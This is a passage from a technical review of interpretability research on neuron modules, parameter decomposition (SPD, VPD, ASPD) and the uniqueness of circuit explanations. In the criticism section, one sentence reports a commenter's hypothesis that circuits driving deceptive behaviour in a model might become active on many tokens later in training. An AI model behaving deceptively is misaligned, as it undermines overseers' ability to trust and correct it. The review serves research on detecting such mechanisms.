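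Han and colleagues also found that the separation weakens in larger groups. When they selected the top 5% of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B instead of the top 0.1%, swapping lowered scores by 43 points within a domain and 17 points in other domains. The most influential neurons are fairly specialised, but no sharp boundary separates them from the rest.

The paper does not report removing random groups of neurons. The comparison between domains partly makes up for this, since it removes groups of about the same size that matter for another task. Removing random groups would still help show how much of the 4-point cross-domain effect of removing the physical neurons comes from general disruption.

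Tasks in the same domain share vocabulary, so as a further control the researchers tried to recover the four domains from the wording of the prompts alone. The best of four text-similarity measures reached an adjusted Rand index of 0.39, half the score obtained from the neurons. The researchers also tested GPT-2, which handled the language tasks well but almost never answered both versions of a reasoning question correctly. GPT-2 showed little separation among the kinds of reasoning, but it is also hundreds of times smaller, so the comparison does not distinguish the effect of ability from that of size.

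The labels are more trustworthy than a description written afterwards, because the researchers fixed them in advance and used ablations to test them on tasks they had not used to select the neurons. The link to the brain is less certain, because Han and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured brain activity on many of these tasks, so some assignments are informed guesses.

Han and colleagues put grammar and word meaning in the same domain and studied neurons inside the layers, so their results are compatible with the poor separation of syntax and meaning in single coordinates.

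### Groups found from activity alone

Selecting neurons by task can only find modules for tasks that somebody thought to include. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, grouped neurons without giving the method any task labels. They used three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and recorded each neuron's average strength of response to each text sample. They then divided neurons and samples into $K$ paired groups at the same time, looking for the division with the highest score:

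$$\mathcal{L} = \xi \times \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \dfrac{1}{|U_k||S_k|}}$$

$\xi$ is the average activity of neurons on the samples in their own group. Group $k$ has $|U_k|$ neurons and $|S_k|$ samples, and the fraction raises the score when groups are similar in size. The algorithm moves each neuron to the group that gives the highest score, does the same for each sample, and repeats until nothing moves.

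The method scored higher than k-means and four other clustering methods, but mostly because its groups were more even in size. With 20 groups in the largest model, it scored 9.0 and k-means scored 0.4. Its average activity within groups was only about 12% higher, while its balance term was about 18 times as large. A network's real modules could easily differ greatly in size.

The groups also could not overlap, because the method assigns every neuron to exactly one group. With one group per context, the method would have to put a neuron from the AB pathway in either A or B. So the "decoupled" modules in the title are partly a consequence of the method.

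In a more independent test, Yu and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify a sample's category from the average activity of each group. With 15 groups in the largest model, the classifier was right for 82.4% of new samples, compared with 79.1% for the best of the other clustering methods and about 14% for chance. They did not test random groups of neurons, whose averages might also contain much information about the category. They also did not remove any group, so the study shows which neurons tend to be active together but not whether a skill depends on them.

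The data may also have helped produce familiar groups, such as those that look like coding or writing. The researchers used equal numbers of samples from seven categories, including coding, mathematics, translation and writing, and kept only samples that clearly fitted one category.

### How far to trust machine-written labels

To name the groups, Yu and colleagues took the samples that activated each one most strongly, put them all in a single prompt, and asked another language model what the samples in each group had in common. Its labels included "Creative Writing & Narrative Generation" and "Algorithmic & Competitive Programming Problems". The researchers do not report checking whether these labels were accurate.

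These labels call for caution for three reasons. The examples that activate a group most strongly may not represent what it does at ordinary levels of activity. The labelling model sees only the text samples, so it can describe what they have in common but not what the neurons do with them. A language model can also nearly always find some common theme, so a plausible label is weak evidence that the group has a single function.

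One label in the sample reply was "Short, Direct Queries", which describes a type of prompt rather than a skill. The label could reflect only prompt length. Each activity value is an average over the words in a sample, so any standard opening text has more weight in a short prompt. Yu and colleagues nevertheless treat direct queries as a simple function that the model handles in its early layers.

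A label is more useful if it can be used to make predictions that could fail. Someone who had only the label could predict which of the 1,400 held-out samples would activate the group most. If those predictions were accurate, a second test would be to remove the group, which should harm the named skill more than removing a random group of the same size. Only the second test could justify calling the label the group's function.

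Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, used machine-written labels at an earlier stage. They asked ChatGPT 3.5 which cognitive skills, such as reasoning or working memory, the questions in 174 multiple-choice datasets required. Their modules were whole weight matrices in three models of the Llama 2 family, each with about 7 billion parameters. For each dataset, they pruned the weights that seemed to matter least and recorded how much of each matrix remained. They then linked skills to matrices through the datasets and grouped matrices associated with similar skills into communities.

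The skill labels helped determine the communities, so they did not come directly from activity. Each community had a statistically distinct mix of skills. But when the researchers grouped the skills by the matrices they relied on, the groups did not match standard categories such as memory, language and social cognition. The adjusted Rand index stayed between about −0.05 and 0.08, close to chance.

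Errors in the skill labels could be part of the reason. If ChatGPT attributes reasoning to nearly every question, reasoning will be linked to nearly every matrix. The categories come from research on people, and it is unclear what working memory means for a language model answering a multiple-choice question.

Bhandari and colleagues used pruning to help build the communities, but did not test the communities by removing them. Instead, they fine-tuned only the matrices in the community for a set of skills, and compared this with fine-tuning the same number of randomly chosen matrices. The community's matrices changed more than the random ones, but accuracy was not clearly better. Fine-tuning every matrix gave the highest accuracy.

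The communities did not pass this test, which compares them fairly with random groups. However, fine-tuning measures where a model can learn a skill, which may differ from where it already performs it. Other matrices might compensate during training even if removing the community would harm the model.

Whole matrices may also be too large to reveal specialisation. Han and colleagues found that the neurons for all four of their domains were concentrated in the same middle and late layers, though the domains used largely different neurons there. A single matrix in one of those layers would serve language, arithmetic, physical reasoning and social reasoning, even if each domain relied on different rows of its weights.

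## Dividing weights into parts that are needed only sometimes

If one matrix serves several skills, the parts that matter may be smaller than a matrix without being single neurons. Parameter decomposition looks for such parts by dividing the weights into pieces and learning a gate for each piece, instead of grouping neurons by their gates. It tests pieces by removing them, as the ablation experiments do with neurons, but it does so as part of the search. The network needs a piece on a given input if removing all or part of that piece would change the output.

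### What a piece is

The current methods write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^T$$

Each piece measures how far the input points along one direction, $v_c$, and writes that amount along another, $u_c$. A gated neuron has the same form, with its incoming weights in place of $v_c$ and its outgoing weights in place of $u_c$. But a piece belongs to a single matrix, and its two directions can combine any number of neurons. A matrix can also have more pieces than rows or columns.

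The gates also differ in meaning. A closed ReLU gate blocks a signal in the network itself. In parameter decomposition, the original network always uses all its weights, and the gate is a prediction of how much of a piece of them could be removed. Its value, the causal importance $g$, is 1 if the whole piece is needed and 0 if any amount of it could be removed.

The first version, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), made every component as large as the whole network, so a hundred components took a hundred times the memory. It also used gradients to estimate which components mattered for an input, then kept a fixed number of them. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, point out that such estimates are often poor and that nobody knows the right number in advance. Their method, SPD, replaces both steps with learned gates:

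1. Start with random pieces for every matrix, and penalise the squared difference between their sum and the original weights.
2. Give each piece a very small network of its own, which reads $v_c \cdot x$ and predicts the causal importance $g$.
3. Draw a random number $r$ between 0 and 1 for each piece, and multiply the piece by $m = g + (1-g)r$. A piece with $g = 1$ stays whole, and one with $g = 0$ can end up anywhere between absent and whole.
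4. Run the network with these altered weights, and penalise any change in its output.
5. Penalise the total of all the $g$ values (each raised to a chosen power), so that few pieces count as needed.

Gradient descent adjusts the pieces and the gates together. The original weights stay fixed.

### An example with two pieces

Suppose a network is a single matrix, and every input is a multiple of either (1, 1) or (1, −1). Here are two ways to split the matrix into rank-one pieces:

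$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&3\end{pmatrix}$$

The first split follows the directions of the inputs, and the second gives each input neuron its own piece.

| Split | Input | First piece's output | Second piece's output | Pieces needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
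| By direction | (1, 1) | (4, 4) | (0, 0) | 1 |
| By direction | (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (2, −2) | 1 |
| By neuron | (1, 1) | (3, 1) | (1, 3) | 2 |
| By neuron | (1, −1) | (3, 1) | (−1, −3) | 2 |

Suppose the input is (1, 1) and the gates are 1 for the first piece and 0 for the second. If the random number for the second piece is 0.3, the split by direction still gives (4, 4). The split by neuron gives (3, 1) + 0.3 × (1, 3) = (3.3, 1.9), a squared error of 4.9. Removing that error requires raising the second gate to 1, which doubles the penalty on the gates. Training therefore favours the split by direction.

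This preference comes from the data. The input (3, 1) is a mixture of the two directions and needs both pieces under either split. If every input were a mixture, the penalty would not favor either split. *Making sense of parameter space decomposition*, an explanatory post about SPD, describes a case like this from the SPD paper, in which a toy network contains a 2 × 2 identity matrix. The two pieces SPD found had no particular meaning, but every input needed both, so their sum recovered the identity matrix.

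### Why the removal is random, and then worst-case

The same post explains that removing every unneeded piece completely would let a decomposition look simpler by moving the computation into its gates. For the same identity matrix, with inputs that point in any direction, an accurate decomposition needs two pieces for most inputs. A misleading one could have many pieces arranged in a circle, with gates that keep only the piece closest to the input's direction.

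Suppose there are eight such pieces, at 22.5-degree intervals. They add up to four times the identity, so the cheat also needs two filler pieces that together subtract three times the identity and always have a gate of 0. For an input $x$ that lines up with one piece, removing everything else gives exactly the right answer, $x$. With random removal, the typical error is as large as $x$. The worst outputs are $4x$, when the filler is removed and all eight pieces are whole, and $-2x$, when the filler is whole and only the matching piece is left of the eight.

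Random removal easily exposes this cheat, but it can miss rarer failures in a large network. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) found that without further safeguards, some choices of what to remove made a language model's predictions worse than random. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), adds a search for the most damaging choice. A second optimiser adjusts the values of $r$ to make the error as large as possible, while the main optimiser adjusts the pieces and gates to make it small. Training still includes random removal, with equal weight, mainly to keep the process from stalling.

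VPD also uses one transformer to set all the gates together from the activations at every position in the text, instead of setting each gate from its own piece's input alone. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) gives an example of the problem with using only that input. If a sentence mentions a river bank and then a bank manager, both uses of "bank" can get the same causal importance, although the second matters more for what follows "manager".

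A further penalty, which is heavier for pieces that the network needs often, favors splitting pieces that do two unrelated jobs. Splitting such a piece does not lower the original penalty. The new penalty for a piece that is fully needed on $n$ tokens is proportional to $n\log_2(1+n)$, which is about 4,480 for one piece needed on 500 tokens and about 3,990 in total for two pieces needed on 250 each.

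The dimensions in the paper imply that the gating transformer has roughly 540 million parameters, about 19 times as many as the 28 million weights it gates in the main experiment. A ReLU gate opens when one weighted sum is positive, but here the rule for when the network needs a piece is hidden inside a larger network. The explanatory post argues that complex gates are acceptable because random removal stops them from contributing to the answer. Even so, anyone who wants to know when a piece matters has to work it out from examples.

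### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, leaving out the weights that convert tokens to and from numbers. They started with 38,912 pieces across 24 matrices. After training, 9,972 were still in use, and an average token needs 205 of them, or 2.1%.

The table shows how well the model predicts text with different pieces in place. The last column gives the share of the original training run that would produce an equally good model.

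| Pieces in place | Prediction loss | Equivalent training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed pieces, plus random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
| Every piece with $g$ above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Every piece with $g$ above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The needed pieces alone predict text only as well as the original model did about an eighth of the way through its training. The difference in loss looks small because language models improve slowly late in training.

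Removing supposedly unneeded pieces does far more damage when a search looks for the most harmful combination. KL divergence, which measures how far two sets of predictions differ and is 0 if they are identical, was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. Giving all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary equal probability would score at most 10.8. So some combinations of these pieces matter a great deal.

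Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this, but not complete robustness. A network can hold many inactive circuits that each add a little noise, which normally cancels out. A perfect adversary could keep only the circuits whose noise pushes in one direction. Their evaluation limits this by making the adversary use the same choice for a whole batch of texts. They say they don't know how much robustness is enough.

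They compared VPD with transcoders, which are separately trained replacements for a network's neuron layers. A transcoder has many units, few of them active at once, and is trained to predict a layer's output from its input. VPD predicted text better than transcoders with the usual training, for the same number of active parts. That advantage disappeared when the transcoders were also trained on the model's final output. One set of these transcoders raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD.

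However, those transcoders worked well only under their training conditions. Transcoders trained on the original model's activations raised the loss by as little as 0.18 on those activations, but by 2.9 to 3.5 when each received the output of the transcoders before it. VPD raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in every condition. This is good evidence that VPD's pieces stay closer to the original computation, because the transcoders had partly learned to compensate for one another's errors.

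VPD also used about the same number of pieces (6,500 to 7,000, counted with a different threshold) whether it was given half or four times the original number. Transcoders used nearly all the units they were given. Of the units in a small transcoder, 57% had more than one close match in a larger one, which suggests that the larger transcoder had split them. The figure for VPD was 2.7%.

To measure how interpretable the pieces are, the researchers showed a language model several texts on which a piece was needed and one on which it was not, and asked it to find the odd one out. VPD's pieces did about as well as ordinary transcoder units and better than those trained on the final output, but only when the researchers ignored causal importances below 0.1. They justify this cutoff by noting that it barely changes the decomposed model's predictions.

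### Attention, pronouns and an edit by hand

Clustering neurons leaves out attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, and researchers usually study them one at a time. In the model's second layer, Bushnaq and colleagues found a pair of pieces that make tokens attend to the ones just before them. One is in the query matrix, which processes the token that attends, and the other is in the key matrix, which processes the tokens it can attend to. Both pieces have weights in several heads. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them, so the module works across heads.

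The researchers also looked for the smallest set of pieces that could make a single prediction alone. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. The search found six pieces, which raised the probability to 0.895. One group of these pieces carries the information that a princess is female, and the other responds to the verb. But under worst-case removal of the rest, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that included worst-case removal kept 150 pieces, and even these gave only 0.443.

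The six pieces are enough to produce the answer, but they don't fully explain how the model reaches it. The other pieces may suppress competing answers, and nobody would notice this when the pieces that produce those answers are also missing. This is a serious problem for any method that identifies a module by showing that it works alone.

As a practical test, Bushnaq and colleagues edited by hand one piece that was active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)". They changed the direction it writes to so that the model would complete them as surprised faces, ":o". They compared the edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. LoRA trained on 10 examples disrupted nearby text less than the hand edit did, but disrupted other text more. With 947 examples, LoRA did better on both measures. The researchers call their example cherry-picked, since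 the model happened to have a few pieces devoted to emoticons. The edit shows that a piece's description can be accurate enough to act on, but it does not yet show that editing pieces is the best way to change a model.

### Grouping pieces by description length

A module that spans several matrices needs several pieces. VPD's clustering method starts with every piece in its own group and merges groups when that shortens the description of what the network uses. If there are $k$ groups, and the network needs group $i$, made up of $r_i$ pieces, on $s_i$ tokens, the cost is

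$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i\left(\log_2 k + \alpha r_i\right)$$

The first term penalizes naming a group each time it is needed, and the second penalizes examining its contents. The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. A group counts as needed whenever any of its pieces is needed.

Suppose there are 1,024 groups, $\alpha$ is 1, and two single pieces are each needed on 100 tokens. Kept apart, they cost 2 × 100 × (10 + 1) = 2,200. If they share 90 of those tokens, the merged group is needed on 110 and costs 110 × (10 + 2) = 1,320, so merging helps. If they share only five, the merged group costs 195 × 12 = 2,340, and they should stay apart. (This ignores the tiny saving from having one group fewer.)

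Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used the groups, because most pieces were already interpretable. One group they did use links pieces in two layers that respond to opening angle brackets. They did not tune $\alpha$ carefully. The method also compares pieces only on the same token, so it could miss a module in which one piece acts on an earlier token and another on a later one.

### Few patterns or few active parts

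The search for a Rectified Linear Network aims for few gating patterns across the whole dataset. Parameter decomposition aims for few needed pieces on each input. In a table with a row for each piece and a column for each input, the first aim is to have few distinct columns, and the second is to have few 1s in each column. Neither guarantees the other, as three arrangements of 100 pieces show:

| Arrangement | Patterns over the dataset | Pieces on per input |
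|---|---|---|
| Pieces 1–90 on for half the inputs, 11–100 for the rest | 2 | 90 |
| Every possible pair on for some input | 4,950 | 2 |
| 50 fixed pairs, one pair per input | 50 | 2 |

Merging pieces with identical rows would turn the first arrangement into three modules: one that is always on and one for each half of the inputs. Only two modules would be on at a time, but together they would still contain 90 pieces. Because the number of active parts depends on what counts as one part, the clustering objective penalizes every piece in a group.

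The network that answers questions in three contexts resembles the first arrangement. It has only three patterns, but three of its four pathways are on for every input. The language model meets the second aim, since it needs 2.1% of its pieces on an average token. Pieces used at that rate could still form more than $10^{400}$ combinations, so we can't infer much from it about whether a few patterns would describe the model.

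A description with few patterns is easier to understand as a whole because someone could study each pattern in turn, while one with few active parts makes it easier to trace a single answer. Clustering by description length partly combines these advantages because it favors groups of pieces that the network repeatedly needs together.

### Limits and criticism

A commenter on the forum post announcing VPD, also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, objected to the reliance on pieces being needed only sometimes, arguing that the most important circuits are probably useful on many tokens. For example, circuits behind deceptive behaviour might be rare early in a model's training but active much of the time later, if they drove its behaviour.

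One author replied that VPD can find such pieces, and pointed to the query and key pair, which the model needs on 97% and nearly 100% of tokens. The author conceded that the method would struggle to separate many circuits in one layer if every token used all of them. The two-piece example shows why, since the penalty cannot favour one split over another when every input needs both pieces. If the circuits are sometimes used separately, the training objective favours separating them, though the author was unsure whether the optimisation would separate them in practice.

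Different training runs also produce somewhat different pieces. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition from new random starting points, the average similarity between a piece and its closest match in another run was 0.28, on a scale where identical pieces score 1 and untrained pieces score 0.01. They suggest there may be many equally good decompositions rather than one correct set of mechanisms. If so, a piece is a weaker candidate for a module than its clear description might suggest.

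*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) presents the most direct challenge. It applies VPD to one matrix in each of three larger models and compares it with the paper's own method, ASPD. Each ASPD piece shares its gate with a feature of the model's activations, and the pieces are trained to reproduce the output of their own matrix, not the final output of the model. The table shows how often a language model found the odd text out (chance is 20%) and how precisely removing selected pieces changed one chosen feature, compared with removing random pieces, which would score 1.

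| Model | Odd one out, VPD | Odd one out, ASPD | Precision of edits, VPD | Precision of edits, ASPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 37% | 68% | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20% | 62% | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 22% | 57% | 0.9 | 6.7 |

In the two larger models, VPD's pieces were close to meaningless by these measures, and ignoring low causal importances did not help. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the long distance between the matrix and the model's final output, which gives VPD a weak signal to learn from. Adding a penalty at the matrix's own output raised VPD's odd-one-out scores, but only to 25% and 24%.

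These results give reason to doubt that VPD works beyond small models, though the comparison favours ASPD in some ways. Cao and colleagues trained each decomposition on 2 billion tokens, whereas the original VPD run used about 13 billion. Bushnaq and colleagues also warn that several settings need extensive tuning for each new model. Finally, the editing test measures changes at the matrix's output, which ASPD, unlike VPD, learns to reproduce.

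ASPD also drops VPD's requirements that the pieces add up to the original weights and that partly removing unneeded pieces leaves the output intact. Cao and colleagues left these out because they had mixed or negative effects on the scores. But these requirements rule out the circle of pieces in the identity example, where the gates perform the computation. ASPD's pieces are easier to interpret, but it is less certain that they are parts of the original network. Testing them with random and worst-case removal would check this directly.

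## When a functional module matches a human concept

A piece of a network can be easy to label without being a real part of its computation, and a real part can be hard to label. To get from a gating matrix to modules with names such as "grammar" or "animals", a researcher relies on four premises:

1. A few modules are enough to describe the network.
2. The description is the right one, so no rival that divides the network differently fits equally well.
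3. Each module has one job.
4. A person can name that job.

The premise that a few modules are enough is well supported only in small networks trained on small tasks. Even where it holds, the other premises can fail.

### Three hard cases

Four pathways reproduce the ReLU network that answered questions in three contexts, but three of them are each on in two of those contexts. If a job means handling one context, each of these three modules has two jobs. Treating "every context except C" as a single job would describe the AB pathway's gate, but not what the pathway computes, because its largest output is in the block for context C.

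That output corrects other pathways' errors, which is arguably a single job, so the difficulty is naming it. "Error correction" would fit all three context pathways equally well. A more specific label, such as "takes one third off the movement output in block C", makes sense only to someone who already knows what the other pathways add there. The concept of movement, by contrast, can be understood without knowing what the rest of the network does.

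A module can also be easy to name but exist only for the inputs on which researchers recorded the gates. Suppose someone records the six-neuron gating matrix from the start of the report without any inputs from context C:

| Contexts recorded | Neurons with identical gates |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | {1, 2} on in all three; {3, 6} on in A and B; {4} on in A and C; {5} on in B and C |
| A and B only | {1, 2, 3, 6} on in both; {4} on in A; {5} on in B |

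Inputs from contexts A and B alone lead to the wrong description of the network, with one shared module and one module for each context. Most people would expect this division, the modules are easy to label, and the description reproduces the network exactly on the recorded inputs. But inputs from context C would split the shared module and turn on both of the supposedly specialised neurons.

Something similar happens in mixture-of-experts language models, which divide the neurons in a layer into groups called experts and use a router to send each token to a few of them. inneratom-ai found that these neurons look unusually selective only when measured on just the tokens the router sends them. When k-means sorted the tokens instead in two such models, the neurons looked nearly as selective, so much of the selectivity came from dividing up the tokens beforehand. As testingthewaters notes in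 *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate what models will do in situations outside their training data. Modules that depend on the recorded inputs are little help with that.

### Exact descriptions and familiar ones

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes mechanistic interpretability from concept-based interpretability, which describes networks using concepts people already have. By its definition, a mechanistic explanation must be causal, falsifiable and about what is really in the model, but it doesn't have to be familiar. The AB pathway has an exact description of this kind. Its gate, matrix and growth equation predict when it will appear and how large it will become, but none of them corresponds to an everyday word.

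Modes sometimes match familiar concepts. In the example with the canary, salmon, oak and rose, one mode separates animals from plants. However, the two weakest modes, canary versus salmon and oak versus rose, are equally strong, so we can replace them with two mixtures of them without changing the matrix or its learning curve. One mixture groups the canary with the oak, and the other groups the canary with the rose. These mixtures are as correct as the original modes, but they don't match concepts that people use.

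### Whether a description is unique

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the usual standards for a mechanistic explanation lead to a single explanation. They used networks small enough to check large numbers of candidates exhaustively. They first looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that still give the right answers when the rest is removed. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logical operation such as AND or OR. In a network that computed exclusive-or with two hidden layers of three neurons, they found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 consistent readings each, or 45,543 readings in total.

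They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for exclusive-or and looking for neurons that matched each algorithm's intermediate steps. Neurons matched a step if changing them had the same effect on the answer as changing the step. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, in 159 different ways altogether.

A smaller network shows how so many readings can arise. Let the inputs $x$ and $y$ be 0 or 1, and let the output be

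$$\text{ReLU}(x+y) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x+y-1)$$

The first neuron outputs the number of its two inputs that are 1. A cutoff between 0 and 1 makes it an OR neuron, and a cutoff between 1 and 2 makes it an AND neuron. The second neuron is on only when both inputs are 1, so it can only be AND. Reading both neurons as AND fails, because exclusive-or can't be computed from AND alone. But if two identical neurons each supply half of the first neuron's output, one can be OR and the other AND, and three of the four ways to label the pair are consistent.

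Larger networks can have more of this redundancy. When Méloux and colleagues widened both hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches with an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and choosing the smallest circuit did not single one out.

A description based on gates avoids some of this ambiguity. The duplicate neurons have the same gates, so clustering puts them in one group, and a ReLU gate opens at zero rather than at a cutoff the analyst chooses. A Rectified Linear Network also has to pass a much stricter test than these circuits, because it must match the original throughout training, not just give the right answers at the end. But the counterexample to Lemma 4.1 showed a gap in the argument that only one description can pass this test.

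Large models may be less ambiguous than these tiny ones. The number of explanations fell as networks learned more logical operations in parallel, up to about four, perhaps because each operation had fewer spare neurons. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s.

They suggest that several explanations may be acceptable if the aim is only to predict or control a network. For example, physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that make identical predictions. But this does not help match a module to a concept, because two equally predictive descriptions can divide a network into parts with different functions.

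Two follow-ups looked for the same problem in pretrained language models. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran a standard circuit-finding library on GPT-2 small, using a task in which the model must choose which of two names correctly completes a sentence. Mahale tried 15,840 combinations of settings from published work, such as how to remove a component and how to measure the effect, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. Mahale then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short statement about its size and whether it was mainly in the early, middle or late layers.

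Two randomly chosen analyses gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement (41% of the total) described a large circuit in the early layers, and the second most common (28%) described a small one in the late layers. Much of this disagreement is about size, which depends heavily on the settings. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and ignored size in the statements, 27% of pairs still disagreed about the layers. The circuits were more consistent than random ones of the same size, so the method does find something real. But someone who named a module based on a single analysis might have named a different one with other settings.

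Goodfire, where Cammarata works, removed 18 "Lion King" neurons from a language model, which changed its answer to a two-step riddle from "Scar" to "Simba", the character in the intermediate step. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tried something similar with three smaller models and a set of two-step questions. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and set their activity to what it had been when the model answered only the first step. This moved the model's preference to the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while changing 12 random neurons never did.

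Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the model's preferred answer on their own. These included 13 of the 15 lower-confidence cases and 4 of the 13 higher-confidence cases, though Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results. A group can therefore affect the model's answer and have a sensible name without being a single unit.

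### How readable single neurons are

The evidence that people can name what parts of a network do has become much stronger in 2026, at least for single neurons. Cammarata returned to InceptionV1, the image classifier that had convinced many researchers that neurons mix unrelated concepts. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in a version with newer architectural features and the same size and training data.

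The usual explanation for the mixing was superposition, in which unrelated concepts share neurons because the network has too few. To test this, Cammarata trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller versions used broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, instead of combining unrelated concepts. A famous neuron that responded to both cats and cars turned out to detect a V shape they share, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

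The evidence for language models comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Cammarata estimates that 90% of neurons have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

Part of the difference comes from what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Given this history, the combination isn't arbitrary, but someone who saw only the finished neuron would have trouble finding one name for it. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on this choice and on how many weak activations are included, and advises against treating them as precise.

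Tigges and colleagues tested whether descriptions of neurons could predict their behaviour. Given only a description, a language model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage, but the comparison passages were random text, which is easy to rule out. Distinguishing a neuron for Colorado from one for Utah would be a harder test. They also switched neurons off and replaced their strong activations with values simulated from the descriptions. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired. They then used the descriptions to write texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. These predictions could easily have failed, so they are better evidence than a plausible label.

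Shone and Dunlap described neurons by what they add to the model's output, then checked the descriptions by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Recalling a fact involved many neurons, which generally represented related concepts. This is encouraging for modules because it suggests that a group of neurons may at least share a topic. Shone and Dunlap also chose neurons by their descriptions and used them to detect harmful text. These neurons did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so the descriptions are useful but incomplete.

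There is also a theoretical reason to expect readable neurons. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that superposition throughout a network would create too much interference, and that the running total passed between layers needs it much more than the neurons do. She adds that VPD found fewer active pieces in the neuron layers than there are neurons.

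In the news report on Cammarata's essay, however, Chris Potts of Stanford University calls it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that neurons in the image classifier AlexNet were harder to interpret, and captured less of what the network does, than directions that combine many neurons. This might be because of AlexNet's architecture, which is older than InceptionV1's.

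Even if individual neurons were easy to interpret, modules might not be, because a group of neurons can seem to be about a topic when it isn't. In another experiment, Yavuz asked a small model ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the same 12 neurons also reduced this preference on ten new questions.

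But replacing the neurons' activity with their activity from a different capital question changed almost nothing, because they were active at nearly the same level every time. They provide a nearly constant signal that the model relies on, and they show no sign of containing information about any particular city. The experiment can't show whether they respond to capitals, to questions with two options, or to almost any prompt.

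### Networks designed to be readable

Instead of trying to interpret whatever training produces, researchers can design networks with simpler gates. In an ordinary ReLU network, whether a neuron in a later layer is on depends on which earlier neurons are on. Banerjee, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Networks Learn Features from Local Discontinuities in the Label Function*, remove this dependence with the Deep Linearly Gated Network (DLGN). A separate network with no activation functions sets all the gates, so every gate, in any layer, opens on one side of a flat boundary in the original input space. The output is

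$$\hat{y}(x) = \sum_p v_p\, g_p(x)$$

where $g_p(x)$ is 1 if every gate along path $p$ is open and 0 otherwise, and $v_p$ is a fixed number that the network learns for that path.

One test of the DLGN used 30,000 examples with 100 inputs each and labels from a decision tree. Each of the tree's 15 questions was whether a weighted sum of the inputs was positive. Training reduced the angle between each question and the closest of the network's 80 boundaries from 72–80 degrees to 3–6 degrees. The tree's first question had the most boundaries near it, with 13 within about 17 degrees. On its own, that question is almost useless for predicting the label, so methods that build a tree by choosing the most informative question at each step would miss it.

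Banerjee and colleagues used this clustering to recover an accurate tree. They trained a DLGN, took the largest cluster of boundaries as the first question, divided the examples by their answers, and trained a new DLGN on each part. A tree with 15 questions therefore takes 15 networks, so the tree does not directly describe how any single network works. DLGNs were about as accurate as ReLU networks on several real datasets.

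People can follow the order of questions in the resulting tree, which is an improvement over a list of gates. But each question still combines up to 100 inputs with different weights, and that combination may not have a name. The test also used labels that came from a tree, so a tree that fit them was guaranteed to exist.

*Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* (Schug, 2026) instead changes the neuron layers of a language model. Its design, sgatlin, has a very large pool of neurons with no activation function. A gating network scores all the neurons and selects eight for each token in each of several parallel channels. When those gates are fixed, the layer is a linear map built from a few neurons, like the pathways of a gated linear network. However, the gates can take values other than 0 and 1, and whether a neuron is selected depends on the scores of all the others.

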